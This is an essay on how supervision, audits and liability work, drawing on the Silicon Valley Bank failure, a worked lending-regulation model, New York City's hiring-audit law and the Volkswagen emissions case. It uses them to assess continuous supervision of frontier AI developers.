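Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. A dedicated team of supervisors oversaw it at the time and had already identified much of what was wrong. The best account of how this happened is the Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, and published that April.

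The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's preparations for a loss of deposits |
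| May 2022 | Issued three findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered its management rating and judged its governance deficient |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how it managed interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Were still preparing an agreement that would have made the bank fix its problems |

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. It had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued a formal finding on this only four months before the failure. In the meantime, the bank had changed an assumption in its risk model, which lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds it held. Supervisors had been escalating for sixteen months when customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day.

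In his review, Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also explained why the supervisors were slow. Until 2021 the bank belonged to a group of smaller institutions with lighter rules and a smaller supervisory team. The larger team that took over needed time to get to know the bank. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

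The review comes from the agency that made the mistakes, and much of its criticism is of policies that Barr's predecessor put in place before Barr arrived in July 2022. But it is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because it shows that officials had the information and powers they needed but didn't use them in time.

This is a difficulty for Wills, who relies on supervisors to escalate serious findings. An AI developer can also grow faster than its supervisors can keep up. Under AB 1, evaluators would arrive only once a company spends more than $100 million a year, and they would have to learn how it works while its models were improving fastest. A developer can also lower a reported risk by changing how it tests a model, just as the bank did by changing its assumption.

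### Whether supervision is fit for purpose

In July 2026 Daniel Tarullo argued in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that such failures are likely to recur. Tarullo is a Harvard law professor who oversaw bank regulation as a governor of the Federal Reserve until 2017. He notes that the problems at Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed in spring 2023 lasted for years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Light-touch leadership makes failure more likely, and he cites reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. But he thinks supervision will sometimes fail badly even when the people in charge believe in it.

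He explains that nobody can directly measure how likely a bank is to fail, so regulations set requirements for things officials can measure, such as how much of its owners' money a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank can meet those requirements and still find new ways to take risks, which supervisors are supposed to go inside the bank and notice.

The bank's secrecy also makes it hard to judge the quality of the supervisors' work. Senior officials can't easily tell whether a team has understood a bank, because they know less about the bank than the team does, and Congress knows even less. Agencies respond by adding procedures and reviews, which make supervisors' work easier to monitor but discourage them from acting on their own judgement. Tarullo points out that these efforts can burden banks with unnecessary demands and make supervision worse at controlling risk.

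An AI supervisor would start in a weaker position than a bank supervisor. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks, but detailed rules on capital and liquidity now imply a standard, and a bank supervisor can ask whether a new practice undermines them. Frontier AI has no comparable rules. A supervisor who wanted to delay a model's release would have to decide how much danger is too much, and defend that decision to a company that had staked a great deal on the release. Some fixed limits would make the job easier, even if supervisors had to use judgement about everything else.

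Tarullo sees some use in small reforms but thinks bringing AI into supervision may ultimately be the best option, since software could search far more of a bank's records than people can. This would pose a particular problem for supervisors of frontier AI developers, because the best tool for reading a developer's logs might be a model made by that developer or one of its rivals.

He also warns against reading too much into three failed banks. The public hears about collapses but rarely about the times a supervisor persuades a bank to drop a reckless plan, so the record can't show how often supervision works. It does show that access and authority aren't enough, and that someone has to be responsible for acting by a certain date.

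### Officials who grow too close

Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to share its views, and they may hope to work there. Regulatory capture is a danger for any agency, but continuous supervision increases it because officials have so much discretion about what to pursue and what to let go. Wills expects the risk to be acute where companies pay far more than the government does, as frontier developers do. He thinks agencies can attract good people by offering them the chance to make important decisions in the public interest, and this probably does attract some people.

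Rotation is the standard safeguard. When an agency moves inspectors before they become too comfortable with a company, it loses some of what they have learned. Seven years at a nuclear plant is a reasonable compromise because the plant changes little in that time. An AI company could go through many generations of models in seven years, so supervisors' knowledge would go out of date anyway and the agency would lose less by using shorter postings. Federal law also bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they have supervised for a year after they leave the agency. A similar rule for embedded evaluators would remove one temptation to be lenient, though it might deter applicants who expect to need another job in such a small industry.

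Agencies can also have a second team review a sample of the first team's work, or compare how different companies handle the same problem. An evaluator who has become used to one developer's weak security may notice the weakness again when she sees how a competitor handles security.

None of these measures would have saved Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors criticised the bank repeatedly but failed to make it act. A deadline might have helped. The agency could set a date by which the company must fix each serious finding. If the problem remains after that date, the agency would have to either take a stronger step or explain in writing why it won't. This would remove some of the discretion Wills values, but supervisors would still be free to decide what counts as a serious finding.

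People also use "capture" for rules that protect established companies from competition. Mowshowitz expects opponents to make this charge against the California bills and replies that the bills' main restrictions fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a good answer for a start-up well below the thresholds, but a company about to cross them would face new costs just as it was catching up.

### Secrecy and arbitrary power

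A supervisor who can see a developer's most sensitive files is an attractive target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges. If the agency kept its own copies of weights or security plans, hackers could steal them from the agency as well as from the developer. Supervisors can reduce the risk by reading such material on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run. Silicon Valley Bank's customers didn't know it had 31 unresolved findings. AI developers have no depositors who could start a run, so their supervisors have much less reason for secrecy. A supervisor could publish the number and age of each company's unresolved findings and hold back only details that would help a thief or a rival. The public could then see whether anyone was acting on them.

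Supervisors can also have too much discretion. Wills's list of drawbacks includes arbitrary or biased decisions, overzealous officials who block useful products, and companies that can't tell what they have to do to comply. An official could delay one company's model for a fault she tolerates in another's, and a few weeks' delay could be worth a lot of money to the competitor. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would help. Appeals against emergency orders need to be faster still, because taking three months to review a suspension has much the same effect as upholding it.

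The history of banking suggests that supervisors also need moderate penalties. Tarullo describes how the OCC's main legal sanction in the nineteenth century was closing a bank, which was so drastic that officials often let violations pass. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. AB 1's power to suspend a model's training is closer to the power to close a bank. If a state could only ask a company to comply or order a shutdown, it would probably rely heavily on asking.

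### The cost of watching closely

Dedicated supervisors are expensive, so governments use them sparingly. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants to supervise, and the Federal Reserve has reserved its most intensive supervision for about eight banking groups. Advocates argue that frontier AI suits this treatment because only about three to six American companies develop it.

Continuous supervision would cost little compared with what large AI developers spend on research. If six developers each had a team of 20 supervisors, the size of a large bank's, and each supervisor cost $500,000 a year including equipment and overheads, the total would be $60 million. Six companies that only just met AB 1's definition of a large developer would spend ten times that on research, and the leading ones spend vastly more. Taxpayers wouldn't have to cover the bill, because developers could pay fees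 towards their own supervision, as nuclear operators and banks already do. The $500,000 figure is invented, but it could be several times higher without changing the conclusion.

Finding 120 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. Evaluators in a small industry also have few places to work afterwards, so their careers depend more on the companies they supervise. The number of developers may also grow. If hundreds of companies can afford to train a dangerous model, a government would have to choose which of them to watch closely. If it used a threshold based on spending, it would watch the richest, which may not be the most careless.

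Continuous supervision was never worth its cost for ordinary uses of AI. Thousands of lenders, insurers and employers use software to sort applicants, and stationing a team in each would cost far more than the damage most of them could do. Large banks are an exception because supervisors already visit them and can ask about credit models while they are there.

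## How much the timing of a check matters: a worked example

Long before anyone regulated AI, economists asked whether the state should control dangerous activities with safety rules or by making people pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that decide the answer: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether they might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

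Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits. A regulator's examination is a third option that comes after the fact, like a lawsuit, but doesn't need a victim who knows enough to sue. With that adjustment, the four factors help to show why the best time to check a credit model may be wrong for a frontier model.

### Shavell's four factors

A homeowner knows better than officials do whether a tree in the garden might fall on the neighbour's garage, so Shavell would leave the precautions to the homeowner. Officials may know more when understanding a risk takes medical or ecological expertise. A lender knows its borrowers and its costs, which is a reason for regulators to let it design its own model and then judge the results. But it may know less than a regulator about discrimination, as the CFPB found when its examiners built fairer models that lenders hadn't looked for. A frontier developer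 knows its model better than officials do, although a government's weapons experts may know more about what a terrorist could do with it. If the company underestimates that danger, the case for rules in advance is stronger.

The two kinds of model differ more clearly in whether the company responsible could pay for the harm. Most lenders could refund the customers they overcharged, but no AI developer could pay for a pandemic. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do is "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy. If premiums depend on risk, the company pays for the danger gradually, before any harm occurs. The law has to require the insurance, because a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against losses it would never have to bear. The paper cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in environmental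 cases, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But an insurer would still have to price a frontier model's risks, and would know about as little about them as an approval office would.

People who cause harm may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to them, or because each victim loses too little to make suing worthwhile. Both problems are common in lending, so the threat of a lawsuit deters lenders only weakly. An examiner with access to a lender's files can find the harm without waiting for a victim to sue. A disaster involving a frontier model might be obvious while its origin stayed unclear, especially if the culprit used a stolen copy.

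The fourth factor, administrative cost, favours waiting. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator that checks everyone in advance also spends money checking careful firms. The saving from waiting could be large if there are thousands of lenders to check, but for a handful of frontier developers it would be small, and tiny compared with the harm a bad model might do.

The factors mostly support examining lenders after the fact, provided officials do it themselves and don't leave it to customers. For frontier models, the inability to pay is a strong reason to require something beforehand, even though regulators know less than they would like.

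Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also worked out how the two methods combine. In his example, an accident at each company would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all. If the regulator relies on that standard alone, it should require every company to spend $86.12 on precautions. This is too much for companies whose accidents would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. Adding liability changes the best standard by an amount that depends on how seriously companies take the threat of being held liable.

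| Company's assets | Chance of being sued after an accident | Better method if only one is used | Best required spending if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

For richer companies, using both methods works better than using either alone, and the regulator can set a lower advance standard because most companies will exceed it. For the poorest, liability adds nothing, so the regulator has to rely entirely on the advance standard. The same reasoning suggests that a light check before launch, such as the EU's self-assessment for credit models, is reasonable only if companies believe they may be examined afterwards.

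### A lender, a regulator and an uncertain economy

Gillis and colleagues isolate the effect of timing with a small model of a lender. The lender can choose a risky policy that lends to many people, a conservative policy that lends only to very safe borrowers, or an imprecise policy that makes pointless errors. The economy then turns out strong or weak. The numbers below are in arbitrary units, and the regulator's "utility" measures how good the regulator considers the result.

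| Policy | Lender's profit, strong economy | Lender's profit, weak economy | Regulator's utility, strong economy | Regulator's utility, weak economy | Visible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Great if strong, bad if weak |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good either way |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bad either way |

Before choosing, the lender gets a hint about the economy from its training data. Three-quarters of the time the hint is encouraging, and a strong economy follows with a probability of 2/3. One-quarter of the time it is discouraging, and a weak economy is certain to follow. That makes three possible histories:

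- encouraging hint, strong economy: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2
- encouraging hint, weak economy: 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4
- discouraging hint, weak economy: 1/4 × 1 = 1/4

After an encouraging hint, the risky policy earns the lender (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 4.67 on average, against (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 1) = 3 for the conservative one. The regulator also prefers the risky policy, which yields (2/3 × 5) − (1/3 × 1) = 3 against 2. They disagree only after a discouraging hint, when the lender's own data point to trouble ahead. The lender still prefers the risky policy, for a profit of 2 instead of 1, but the regulator would get −1 instead of 2.

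### Five ways to regulate the lender

Gillis and colleagues compare five regimes. An audit costs the regulator *c*, while checking an input ban or looking at outcomes is free.

| Regime | What the lender does | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | (1/2 × 5) − (1/2 × 1) = 2 | (1/2 × 6) + (1/2 × 2) = 4 |
| Input ban that rules out the risky policy | Always conservative | (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × 2) = 2 | (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 1) = 2.5 |
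| Severe penalty for any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before launch | Risky after an encouraging hint, conservative after a discouraging one | (1/2 × 5) − (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) − *c* = 2.75 − *c* | (1/2 × 6) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) = 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | The same as with an audit before launch | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The input ban prevents the good loans as well as the bad ones, so the regulator ends up no better off than with no rule. The outcome penalty has the same effect, because a lender that would be punished for bad luck becomes too cautious. The penalty cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the outcome is bad, for example by excluding the lender from future business. After an encouraging hint, the risky policy now earns only (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 6) = 2, less than the 3 from being conservative.

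A milder penalty would do much better. If a bad outcome merely wiped out the lender's profit, the risky policy would earn (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 0) = 4 after an encouraging hint, which is more than 3, and 0 after a discouraging one, which is less than 1. The lender would then do exactly what the regulator wants, and the regulator would get the full 2.75 without auditing anyone. With these numbers, any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 has this effect. This supports judging lenders by results, but the table doesn't show it because it uses only the severe penalty.

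Gillis and colleagues mention the milder penalty but warn that it could fail if a strong economy sometimes followed a discouraging hint. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the chance of this were 40%. The regulator would still prefer the cautious policy, which yields 2, to the risky one, which yields (0.4 × 5) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.4. But a lender that can lose no more than its profit would earn 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the risky policy and (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.2 from the cautious one, so it would choose the risky one. A heavier penalty would stop it if it had more to lose. If it didn't, an audit after a bad outcome would also fail, because it relies on the same penalty. An audit before launch would still work, because the regulator would forbid the risky policy.

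When penalties are heavy enough, auditing after a bad outcome is the cheapest way to get the right behaviour. A lender that ignored a discouraging hint would certainly be caught and end up with −6 instead of 1, so it complies. Bad outcomes then occur only when an encouraging hint is wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays for a quarter as many audits as it would before launch. If *c* is 0.6, the regulator gets 2.75 − 0.6 = 2.15 by auditing before launch and 2.75 − 0.15 = 2.6 by waiting. Compared with having no rule, auditing before launch is better only if *c* is below 0.75, while waiting is better as long as *c* is below 3.

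The lender makes the same loans under both kinds of audit, so borrowers are no worse off when the regulator waits, and timing affects only the cost of enforcement. This is the best argument for after-the-fact examination, but it depends on the lender believing that it would be caught and punished. The saving also depends on bad outcomes being uncommon, because waiting would save almost nothing if nearly every lender had a gap in approval rates large enough to trigger an audit.

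Because the lender always complies, officials never find a violation in their audits, even though the policy is working. A legislature that saw a hundred audits without a violation might well cancel the programme, and lenders could then go back to the risky policy. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator commits to its policy in advance.

### When examiners get it wrong

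Gillis and colleagues also assume that an audit always reaches the right answer. The following calculations, which aren't part of their chapter, extend the example by dropping that assumption.

Let *d* again stand for the chance that an audit recognises a violation. After a discouraging hint, a lender that chooses the risky policy keeps its profit of 2 if the examiner misses the violation and gets −6 if the examiner finds it. On average it earns 2(1 − *d*) − 6*d* = 2 − 8*d*. It complies only if this is no more than the 1 it would earn by being conservative:

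2 − 8*d* ≤ 1, so *d* ≥ 1/8.

An examiner who misses seven violations out of eight can therefore still deter the lender, because the lender would risk losing 7 to gain 1. If the worst penalty is losing all profit, the risky policy earns 2(1 − *d*) on average, and the lender complies only if *d* is at least 1/2. Examiners must then be four times as likely to spot a violation as they would under the larger penalty.

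If examiners fall below the threshold, the lender always chooses the risky policy. The economy is weak half the time and each weak economy leads to an audit, so the regulator gets 2 − *c*/2. That is worse than having no rule, because the regulator pays for audits that don't change the lender's choice. It also pays for twice as many audits as when deterrence works. In a real market the drop would be less sudden, since lenders differ in how much they stand to gain and how much they fear being caught.

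An audit before launch also loses value when examiners miss violations, but more gradually. Suppose the regulator blocks the risky policy when it spots a violation but imposes no other penalty, so the lender loses nothing by trying the policy. After a discouraging hint, the regulator gets 2 with probability *d* and −1 otherwise, so its overall utility is 2 + 0.75*d* − *c*. Which audit is better therefore depends on the penalty as well as on how often examiners miss violations.

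| Chance of spotting a violation | Worst penalty | Audit before launch | Audit after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Profit of −6 | 2.15 − *c* | 2.75 − *c*/4 |
| 40% | Profit of 0 | 2.3 − *c* | 2 − *c*/2 |
| 60% | Profit of 0 | 2.45 − *c* | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

Waiting is clearly better in the top and bottom rows, where the threat is strong enough to make the lender comply. In the middle row the threat is too weak, and an audit before launch is better than having no rule if the audit costs less than 0.3. Stopping a violation before launch is a gain even if the lender isn't afraid of the examiner. This matters most for a frontier developer, which could cause harm far greater than any penalty it could pay.

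Examiners can also condemn a lender that did nothing wrong. Let *w* be the chance that this happens when a lender followed an encouraging hint and was unlucky. Under the severe penalty, the risky policy then earns it

(2/3 × 6) + 1/3 × (2 − 8*w*) = 4.67 − 2.67*w*.

Once *w* exceeds 5/8, this falls below the 3 the lender could earn by being conservative. Even an honest lender then refuses borrowers whom the regulator would like it to accept, and the regulator's utility drops back to 2. A penalty that only removes the lender's profit never has this effect, because the risky policy would still earn at least 4 after an encouraging hint.

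A regulator could even get the right behaviour by condemning half of the audited lenders at random. Both *d* and *w* would be 1/2, which is above 1/8 and below 5/8. This works because a bad outcome is itself evidence, since it is three times as likely after a discouraging hint as after an encouraging one. But it would be very unfair, and it would cut an honest lender's average profit after an encouraging hint from 4.67 to 3.33. A real lender might leave the market as a result, an option the lender in this example doesn't have.

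Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) focus on this concern in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. When courts make mistakes, firms can't predict what they will have to pay, which discourages useful businesses from starting and innovating. They suggest that the state learn something about firms' risks in advance and use it to set safety standards. A firm that met the standard would face a smaller penalty after an accident, or in some situations none. A lender that had passed an agreed fair-lending test before launch would then have some protection from a mistaken examiner. This protection is a good reason for a modest check beforehand, even where the threat of a later examination is the main deterrent.

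### Summaries that hide the problem

A poor description of a model can make an audit useless however skilled the examiner is. Suppose a summary of the lender's policy shows whether it is accurate but can't separate the risky policy from the conservative one. The regulator can then forbid only the imprecise policy, which the lender never wanted, and gets 2 − *c* after paying for the audit. If instead the summary shows only whether the policy is risky, the regulator can forbid the risky policy after a discouraging hint. The lender will then choose the conservative policy over the imprecise one without being told, because that earns it 1 instead of 0, and the regulator gets the full 2.75 − *c*.

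Both summaries are equally detailed, since each sorts three policies into two groups, but the useful one keeps the distinction on which the lender and the regulator disagree. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) gives the example of a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their house. Having one may suggest that an applicant is reliable in good times but likely to default in a downturn. A regulator worried about downturns needs to know how a model treats these credit lines. A summary of how the model treats past defaults could describe most of its behaviour and still leave this out.

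The test used a sample of about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The scoring model drew on more than 500 variables, but an imaginary regulator saw only a simple description of it based on a few of them. The regulator could set limits on what that description showed, and within those limits the lender could make the model as accurate as it liked.

| What the regulator requires | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
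|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 percentage points |
| A very simple model that it can understand in full | About 3.5 points |
| Limits based on the variables that best summarise the scores overall | 0.9 points |
| Limits based on the variables most closely related to group differences | Close to zero |

Full transparency did little for minority applicants, and the very simple model it required also predicted repayment considerably less accurately. Blattner and colleagues show mathematically that a regulator should insist on simple models only when its disagreement with the company is harder to describe than the model the regulator would ideally want. In most lending cases, the disagreement is probably easier to describe. However, these results come from policies simulated on past data, and the simulated regulator knew exactly what it was worried about. It also had estimates of each person's race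 or ethnicity, based on names and locations. A regulator without that information would struggle to choose the right variables.

### What the example leaves out

The worst result in the lending example is a loss of only 1 for the regulator, who can start afresh the next year. If the loss were 10, the risky policy would yield (2/3 × 5) − (1/3 × 10) = 0 even after an encouraging hint. The regulator would never want it, and a simple ban, with a utility of 2, would beat both kinds of audit. Having no rule would yield (1/2 × 5) − (1/2 × 10) = −2.5. The ban becomes the best choice once the loss exceeds 4. Gillis and colleagues likewise see more value in restrictions before training when a company's aims conflict severely with the regulator's, and they connect this with fears that AI could threaten human existence. The case for such restrictions is stronger still when harm is irreversible, because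 a penalty can't restore what was lost.

Everyone in the example also knows in advance what could go wrong. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use an AI system, and that governments should pay more attention to what happens after harm occurs. This is a fair criticism of relying on approval alone. But an audit that starts after a bad outcome has a similar weakness, because somebody has to recognise the outcome as bad. An unfamiliar kind of harm could continue for years before anyone starts an audit.

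In this example, the lender and the regulator meet only once. In reality they may deal with each other for decades, which probably helps the regulator. A lender that expects to stay in business for a long time has more to lose from exclusion, and one that breaks a rule can face closer checks the next time. Officials should also get better at auditing as they audit more lenders.

Finally, the lender's policy in this example stays the same after launch. If the lender retrained its model every quarter and each version needed an audit, four audits would reduce the regulator's utility to 2.75 − 4*c*. Checking before launch would then be worthwhile only if each audit cost less than about 0.19. Auditing only after a bad outcome would avoid most of these audits, but it works only if the lender has kept the version that made the loans and the data it had at the time.

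## Whether examiners know what to look for

In the lending example, examiners could miss seven violations out of eight and still deter the lender, as long as the penalty was severe. Real examiners may miss even more. Their chance of recognising a violation depends on how clear the rule is, what the company has recorded, and whether anyone has seen this kind of failure before.

### What an examiner needs

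An examination after the fact requires a rule definite enough to breach, a sign that would reveal a breach, a baseline to compare the sign with, records that preserve it, and staff who can recognise it. The refusal letters that American lenders send are a fairly easy case because an examiner can have all five.

| What the examiner needs | When checking a refusal letter | What happens without it |
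|---|---|---|
| A definite rule | The lender must give specific reasons that describe factors it actually scored | She can dislike a letter but can't call it a violation |
| A sign | The letter blames low income, but income barely affected the score | Honest and false letters look alike |
| A baseline | How often a sound method of choosing reasons would have picked a different one | She can't tell a bad method from an occasional error |
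| Records | The letter, the applicant's data, and the version of the model that scored her | She can test only the model the lender uses today |
| Skilled staff | Someone who can work out which of a thousand variables mattered most | The evidence is in the file and nobody notices it |

A vague rule is the least damaging gap, at least in the long run. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that legislators often leave a law vague on purpose, because they can't agree on the details or can't foresee every situation. Courts then settle its meaning case by case, and an examiner's finding can start such a case. But the company learns what the rule meant only after it has acted, so the rule does little to deter it in the meantime.

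The other gaps are harder to repair afterwards.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make violations easy to see with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

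The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

The law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, or its tool may be exempt because it counts for slightly less than the interview. An inspector can tell which only by finding out how managers use the scores.

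The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt describe the auditors' method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. They also repeated the department's own review of 32 companies.

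The department had found one problem among those companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several of these problems.

If all 17 were real violations, the department recognised about 6% of them. That is half the rate needed to deter the lender in the worked example, even under the severe penalty. The comparison is rough, because the state auditors didn't prove the violations and an employer's incentives differ from a lender's. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so most of the difference in what they found probably comes from how they checked. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that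 the department used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

A perfect review of the 32 companies would also have missed the law's most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing an audit. The department took the names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits, so a company that had published nothing could not have been on the list.

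No one knows how many audits there should be, either. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected every public audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024, 116 in total. That number could mean that most employers ignore the law or that few use tools it covers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and there is no register of tools to check their decisions against. Gutierrez and Metaxa also report extensive difficulty finding and archiving the audits and extracting information from them, even though the law was meant to make the audits public.

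The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because its own review found so little of what another team found. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations.

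The audit describes the department as it was in mid-2025. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has since taken over, with more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The department may well do better now, but nobody has repeated the comparison.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Skilled staff with a precise rule can also miss a violation if they always look in the same place. American regulators had an exact limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, and tested for it in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool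 EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The EPA checked cars after they went on sale, but it tested only a few dozen a year, also in a laboratory. Neither these tests nor the follow-up tests that manufacturers had to run indicated a problem with Volkswagen.

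The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how European diesels performed in ordinary American driving. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. Two of the three cars also went through tests in the California regulator's laboratory, so the engineers could compare official-style results with those from the road.

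The engineers still needed a baseline, because the United States had no standard for what a car should emit on the road. Daniel Carder, who led the university's emissions centre, later explained in a West Virginia University article (2017) how an engineer would judge a gap between road and laboratory emissions. A trip average three or four times the laboratory level wouldn't surprise him, but a factor of 20 would indicate that the car was controlling its emissions differently on the road. Even that wouldn't prove a violation, because regulators might have agreed to the difference, and the engineers had no way of knowing whether they had.

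The outsiders succeeded mainly because they asked a different question. They weren't looking for a cheat and had no reason to repeat the official test. They also had little money. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, while the proposed budget was about $194,000. Regulators could easily have afforded the same study, so their attachment to the standard procedure was probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

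The regulators, unlike the engineers, could make Volkswagen explain its results. An employee told them the truth in August 2015, and the company admitted in September that it had used the software. A week after issuing its violation notice, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for such software. An examiner of AI can likewise compare how a system behaves on a standard test with how it behaves for customers.

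### What reading the code can settle

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor always necessary to show that a company made its decisions properly. Reading the program may therefore not be enough for an examiner who is concerned that results can mislead.

Access to the source code isn't enough, because experts miss errors when they read it. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that affected much of the internet, went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could read. With machine learning, the rule is in the model's weights, not in the code. The code in the file may also differ from the code that made the decision, and a program's behaviour can depend on other software on the same computer or on the time of day.

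Randomness makes this worse. Suppose an agency awards visas by lottery and an official reruns the program until a friend wins. The code is fair and could have produced the winning result, so neither the code nor the result reveals the fraud. In a real case, an employee of the American association that ran the Hot Lotto game installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used it to buy winning tickets.

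There is also a mathematical limit on what examiners can check. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given "nontrivial" property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any lending program ever gives different answers to two applicants who differ only in race. For any program P, we could write a lending program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, approves every white applicant and refuses every black one. This new program discriminates if P finishes and otherwise never decides anything, so the checker could tell whether any program P will finish. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

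The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent an examiner from proving something about a particular program. If a lender's scorecard adds up ten numbers and race isn't among them, she can verify in a minute that changing only an applicant's race leaves the score the same. Programmers can also design software so that others can prove certain facts about it, as they do for some aircraft systems.

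The practical obstacle to testing a large credit model is usually the number of cases. A model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of inputs, far too many to test, even though the model always finishes running and each test is easy. Kroll and colleagues conclude that testing finished software can never give complete assurance about inputs nobody has tried, and that companies should design systems so that they can be checked later. Kroll's later paper, *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), disputes the idea that algorithms are mysterious by nature. Choosing a system nobody can examine is a design decision, and a regulator can hold the company responsible for it.

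### Evidence a company has to create in advance

The main tool that Kroll and colleagues propose is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A lender runs its model file through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters and a separate key. Before scoring anyone, it publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the model, and keeps the model and the key secret. Two years later, an examiner can demand the file and the key and check them against the string. If the lender has changed even one weight, the check fails.

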